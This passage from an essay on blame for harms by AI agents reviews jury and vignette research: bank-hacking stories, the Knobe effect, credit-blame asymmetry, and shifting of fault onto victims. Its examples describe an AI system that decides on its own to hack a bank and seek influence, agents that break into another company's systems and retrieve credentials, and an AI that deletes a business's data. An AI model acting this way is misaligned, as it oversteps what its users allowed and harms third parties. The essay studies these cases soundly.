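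Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmations and stop reading them, and calls for experiments to find out whether they do. *Delegating to Machines* also warns that people who face too many approvals will approve everything. Yao's standard partly addresses this by requiring the agent to describe the planned act. "Accept the standard terms" barely describes it, but "Agree to pay up to £80,000 if the organ is damaged" would have made Ruth stop. A court should therefore ask both whether the user approved the act and what the agent had told her about it, and give little weight to an approval that was her twentieth in a row.

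Logs also usually belong to the company with the most to lose from them. On 10 September, OpenAI told the Australian government by email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, OpenAI published a statement that listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The first review may have been incomplete. But the government could examine only its own computers, so it depended on OpenAI to learn what the model's instructions were and what the model had been looking for.

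Yao's rule that courts should assume the worst about missing records gives companies a reason to keep them, but not to read them promptly. OpenAI had the records of the Medicare breach from the day it happened, but found them nearly two months later, in a review of billions of test and training runs. It began that review only after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

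## How do people divide blame between user, developer and model?

If one of these incidents reached an American jury, people with no special training in law or computing might have to decide who was at fault and by how much. Psychologists study such judgements mostly by having participants read vignettes, which are short invented stories, and rate the characters in them.

### One hacked bank, three instructions

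Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five vignette studies with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". Without being told to, the system hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

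Participants rated how much each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved, how far it could have foreseen the loss, and how likely the loss would have been without it. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more didn't require blaming another less. In the first study, participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The second study varied how much of the plan was Brown's.

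| What happens in the story | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the system to get money by hacking the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown asks for money, and the system chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Brown only mentions his political plans and his need for funds. The system decides to seek money and influence, and chooses hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The ratings for causing the loss followed the same pattern. Participants were much harsher on a user like Dennis, who names the crime, than on one like Gwen, who names only the goal. This roughly matches the legal difference between purpose and the lower grades of fault. Leaving out the method cut Brown's blame by 37 points, which would suit a user who hopes for a crime but doesn't want to ask for one. The dice experiment by Köbis and colleagues suggests that such users are common.

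The last row is odd because Brown gave no instruction and still got about as much blame as when he asked for money. One possible reason is that asking how much blame a man deserves suggests that he deserves some. The ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 35 points, so many participants must have blamed him far more or far less than the average of 49.

### Swapping the person and the machine

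In the third study, the AI system gives the instruction and Brown does the hacking. Comparing these stories with the earlier ones shows how much blame a person and a machine each get for the same contribution.

| Contribution | Blame if a person makes it | Blame if an AI system makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the other to hack the bank | 86.7 | 57.3 |
| Carrying out that order | 87.1 | 47.4 |
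| Telling the other only to generate money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Choosing to hack the bank after that vague request | 93.9 | 73.7 |

Participants blamed the person more than the machine in every row. They blamed Brown as much for following a machine's order as for giving an order, so they would probably have had little sympathy for Neil, the landlord who sent the threatening letter his AI assistant suggested.

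Carro and Lagnado think the reason is autonomy. A man can refuse when a chatbot tells him to rob a bank, so if he goes ahead, he probably wants the money too. People may think an AI system that obeys an order had less choice. This explanation is plausible, but the swapped stories are also strange. In them, the AI system wants to finance its own political campaign, and one version calls it "rogue". Some participants may have given it low ratings because they couldn't take it seriously.

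People sometimes blame machines as much as humans, or more. In earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review, participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, but in healthcare they judged people and AI systems about equally.

### Adding the developer

The fourth study added the developer, the company that built the AI system. In one version, Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had released the system to get ahead of competitors despite knowing from its own tests that it could suggest ways to attack banks. Brown scored 87.5 for blame, the developer 77.8 and the AI system 49.2. In the other version, the AI system chooses hacking while Brown is out, and the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. Here the developer scored 82.2, the AI system 68.5 and Brown 36.4.

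The developer's blame did not differ significantly between the two versions, although ignoring a known danger is normally worse than failing to look for one. But Brown is also a criminal in one version and merely inattentive in the other, so the stories don't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

When the AI system had chosen the method, naming the developer reduced Brown's rating for causing the loss from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1, and his blame rating from 49.7 to 36.4. When he had ordered the hacking, neither rating changed significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence reduces what people attribute to the user but not what they attribute to the AI system. The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is weak, because the AI system's ratings also fell, by five or six points, and its fall did not differ significantly from Brown's in a direct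 test.

In the version where Brown orders the hacking, participants put the likelihood of the loss without him at 59 when the story included a careless developer, compared with about 23 when it didn't. Perhaps they thought somebody else would have misused the system. But they blamed Brown just as much. This agrees with Kutz's view of the bombing of Dresden, that people can be fully accountable for a harm that would have happened without them.

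The fifth study described the AI system as two components, a language model that plans and an "agentic tool" that carries out the plan. When the system chose hacking, the tool scored 79.3 for blame, the language model 69.9 and Brown 28.2, down from 49.7 when the system was described as a single thing. Describing the software in more detail may therefore reduce the blame on the user. However, the story's ending also changed, from Brown's political ambitions to a reminder that he hadn't asked for a crime, and this may account for part of the fall.

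Real developers also try to influence how people see their role. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot designs, participants differed over whether the company, the model or the users were responsible. Some saw a company's warnings about its chatbot as an attempt to deflect blame, but the warnings also made them less sure who was responsible.

### The chairman who didn't care

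Carro and Lagnado describe the developer in their stories as not intending to cause the loss. Their participants might have disagreed, because people use the word "intentionally" in a surprising way.

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, the chairman approves a plan that will raise profits and harm the environment, saying he cares only about the profits. In the second, the plan will help the environment instead, and he says the same thing. Among people who read the first story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read the second said he did not help it intentionally. His attitude seems the same in both stories, so the difference apparently comes from whether the side effect is good or bad. Philosophers call this the Knobe effect.

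*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger difference. In the harmful case, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the helpful case. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants gave him an average of 5.2 for blame and 2.4 for praise. The effect was stronger among people in managerial jobs and weaker among first-generation immigrants.

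The Knobe effect may not be universal. *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a study of 416 Iranian university students, tested eight harmful and eight helpful scenarios and didn't find the effect in any of them, although only 26 students read each one. McGuire (2014) argues that the effect is an artefact of thought experiments and doesn't reflect how people ordinarily use the word "intentionally".

If the effect carries over to courtrooms, it matters for developers. Suppose a manager at the company behind Walter's chatbot hears that a new version will keep customers talking for longer and will make some of them ill. He releases it anyway, saying he cares only about subscriptions. The illness is neither his end nor his means, so he doesn't have direct intent. Most people would probably still say he harmed those customers intentionally. Since the *Model Penal Code* defines "intentionally" as "purposely",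 jurors who relied on their ordinary sense of the word could find him guilty of a higher grade of fault than the legal definition supports. A judge would have to explain the legal meaning to them carefully.

The comparison with the chairman has limits. He hears that the harm will happen, while a developer usually hears that it might. Knobe also asked only whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", and someone can say yes without thinking the harm was his goal. The man who is paid to pump poisoned water is a similar case.

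Philosophers disagree about what causes the effect. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. If so, jurors who use that concept can't decide whether a company acted intentionally before judging whether it did something bad, because the second judgement affects the first. Others think the effect arises because people draw further conclusions about the chairman's attitudes, or because their wish to blame him distorts their judgement. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues think no single explanation is likely to fit everyone, since the strength of the effect varies between social groups.

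Researchers have also tested the effect on companies and machines. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports that people's willingness to attribute intentions to groups also depends on whether a side effect is good or bad, which makes the comparison between the chairman and a developer company more plausible. In *You Did That on Purpose!*, the effect appeared for a person and for an android, a robot built to look like a person, but not for a humanoid robot. A chatbot has no body, so it is hard to tell from these results how people would judge one.

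### Less credit, but no less blame

People also seem to apply different standards to good and bad results when someone uses AI. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that they are right to do so. A person normally has to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result, but can deserve blame for a bad one just by being careless. A student who has ChatGPT write an essay has done little to earn praise for it, but would be fully to blame if he published it without checking it and it contained a harmful falsehood. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) concludes from this that people who rely heavily on AI risk more blame and can earn less praise.

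*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public agrees in a study of 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. In the study's story, Robin writes a blog post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model personalised on Robin's earlier writing, then skims the post and publishes it. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation.

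For the useful post, using a standard model reduced Robin's credit by 19 points out of 100 in Britain, 25 in the United States and 12 in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) Using the personalised model didn't significantly reduce credit in any of the three countries, apparently because participants thought Robin's own work had contributed to the result.

Using AI didn't significantly lower Robin's blame for the harmful post in any sample, and in Britain it raised Robin's blame by 11 to 13 points. One American's reason was that "if you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

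Robin got more blame than credit in every condition, but Earp and colleagues warn that a point of blame may not equal a point of credit, because participants rated the two on different scales. The fall in credit is better evidence for the asymmetry, since measuring it only requires comparing credit ratings with each other. Robin was careless in every version, so the experiment can't show how people judge someone who checks a post properly and still misses an error.

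These results are consistent with those about the bank, where Brown got less blame when the AI system chose the method. Robin saw the finished text before publishing it, as Carol did with her complaint about the roofer, but Brown never saw the plan to hack the bank. People seem to treat an output as the user's own once the user has seen and approved it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

The credit that users lose doesn't all go to the AI. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) found that people gave an AI partner less credit than a human one for an equal contribution.

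### Do people think machines have guilty minds?

People who blame an AI system may be attributing to it the states of mind that make a person guilty, such as knowledge of a danger. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tested this with a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Participants who thought the system was more sophisticated attributed such states of mind to it more readily and blamed it more.

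*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), by the same researchers, develops the story in a larger experiment with 513 Americans. Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis is an employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. The pollution makes people ill in some versions, while heavy rain prevents the harm in others. Participants thought the action equally wrong whoever did it. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the employee or the company, but whether Jarvis knew about the danger affected blame much more than what Jarvis was.

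Participants could also choose a weaker description of the robot's state of mind, such as "knew" in quotation marks or merely having information. On the whole, they were unwilling to treat the robot's knowledge as only a metaphor. This is more informative than their agreement that the robot knew, because they had already read in the story that it did. They were much more reluctant to say that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, and on average disagreed with that statement for all three kinds of agent. So the experiment suggests that people will attribute knowledge to a machine, but it doesn't show that they attribute a harmful purpose to it.

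Participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain prevented the harm, which is the opposite of what usually happens when people are being blamed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when somebody is actually hurt, people become wary of letting the humans responsible escape blame. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the danger and not quite significant when it didn't.

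### What jurors do with the machine's share

A court can't make an AI system pay, so jurors who would like to blame the system have to assign that blame to someone else or leave it unassigned. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated which they do in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* They taught 199 Americans basic tests of legal fault and gave each of them two of four stories about accidental harm, including a faked kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. These mock jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself.

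Only 36% of participants gave the AI system any fault in either story, whereas it scored high in the bank studies. The instruction in legal fault may explain part of the difference, as may the fixed total, which forced participants to take blame from one party to give it to another.

The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. One participant had first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim of a leaked manuscript, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. Under the common rule that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $15,000 less after this change.

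In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI system, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Much of that was rescaling, in which everyone else's share grows in proportion once the AI system no longer gets a share. But in 27% of cases, the victim or the user got more blame than rescaling would explain.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect from any defendant who carelessly deployed or used the system the full compensation they are owed. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money. It wouldn't return what victims lose when jurors shift blame to them, because courts would still reduce the compensation by the victim's share of the blame.

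The study also casts some doubt on the idea that people blame machines because they see minds in them. Participants who thought the AI systems they use every day could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the one in the story. They may have thought the system in the story was different.

### Blaming and deserving blame

Surveys can show where philosophers are wrong about what people think. Sparrow wrote that "we typically baulk at the idea" of holding machines morally responsible, but many participants in these experiments did not. Surveys can also show lawyers where ordinary judgement departs from a legal definition, as it may with "intentionally". Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so it is useful to know how ordinary people judge causation.

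Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held people responsible even when the AI system had chosen the crime. The results do show that the public would probably find somebody to blame. But Matthias argued that sometimes nobody deserves blame, and a survey can't refute that. On average, participants gave Brown nearly half the maximum blame for telling a chatbot about his political hopes, but that doesn't show he deserved it.

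The stories also state as fact some of the hardest points a trial would have to decide. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI system "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank, and Jarvis the robot "can make its own decisions". Lawyers in a real trial would dispute those descriptions. The developer's lawyers might call the hacking a malfunction triggered by the user's request, while the user's lawyers might call it the predictable result of careless training. The participants also read only a few paragraphs and answered alone, whereas jurors would hear days of evidence and deliberate together. The ratings are a fair guide to how people react once they accept that a machine made a decision, but not to whether a jury would accept it.
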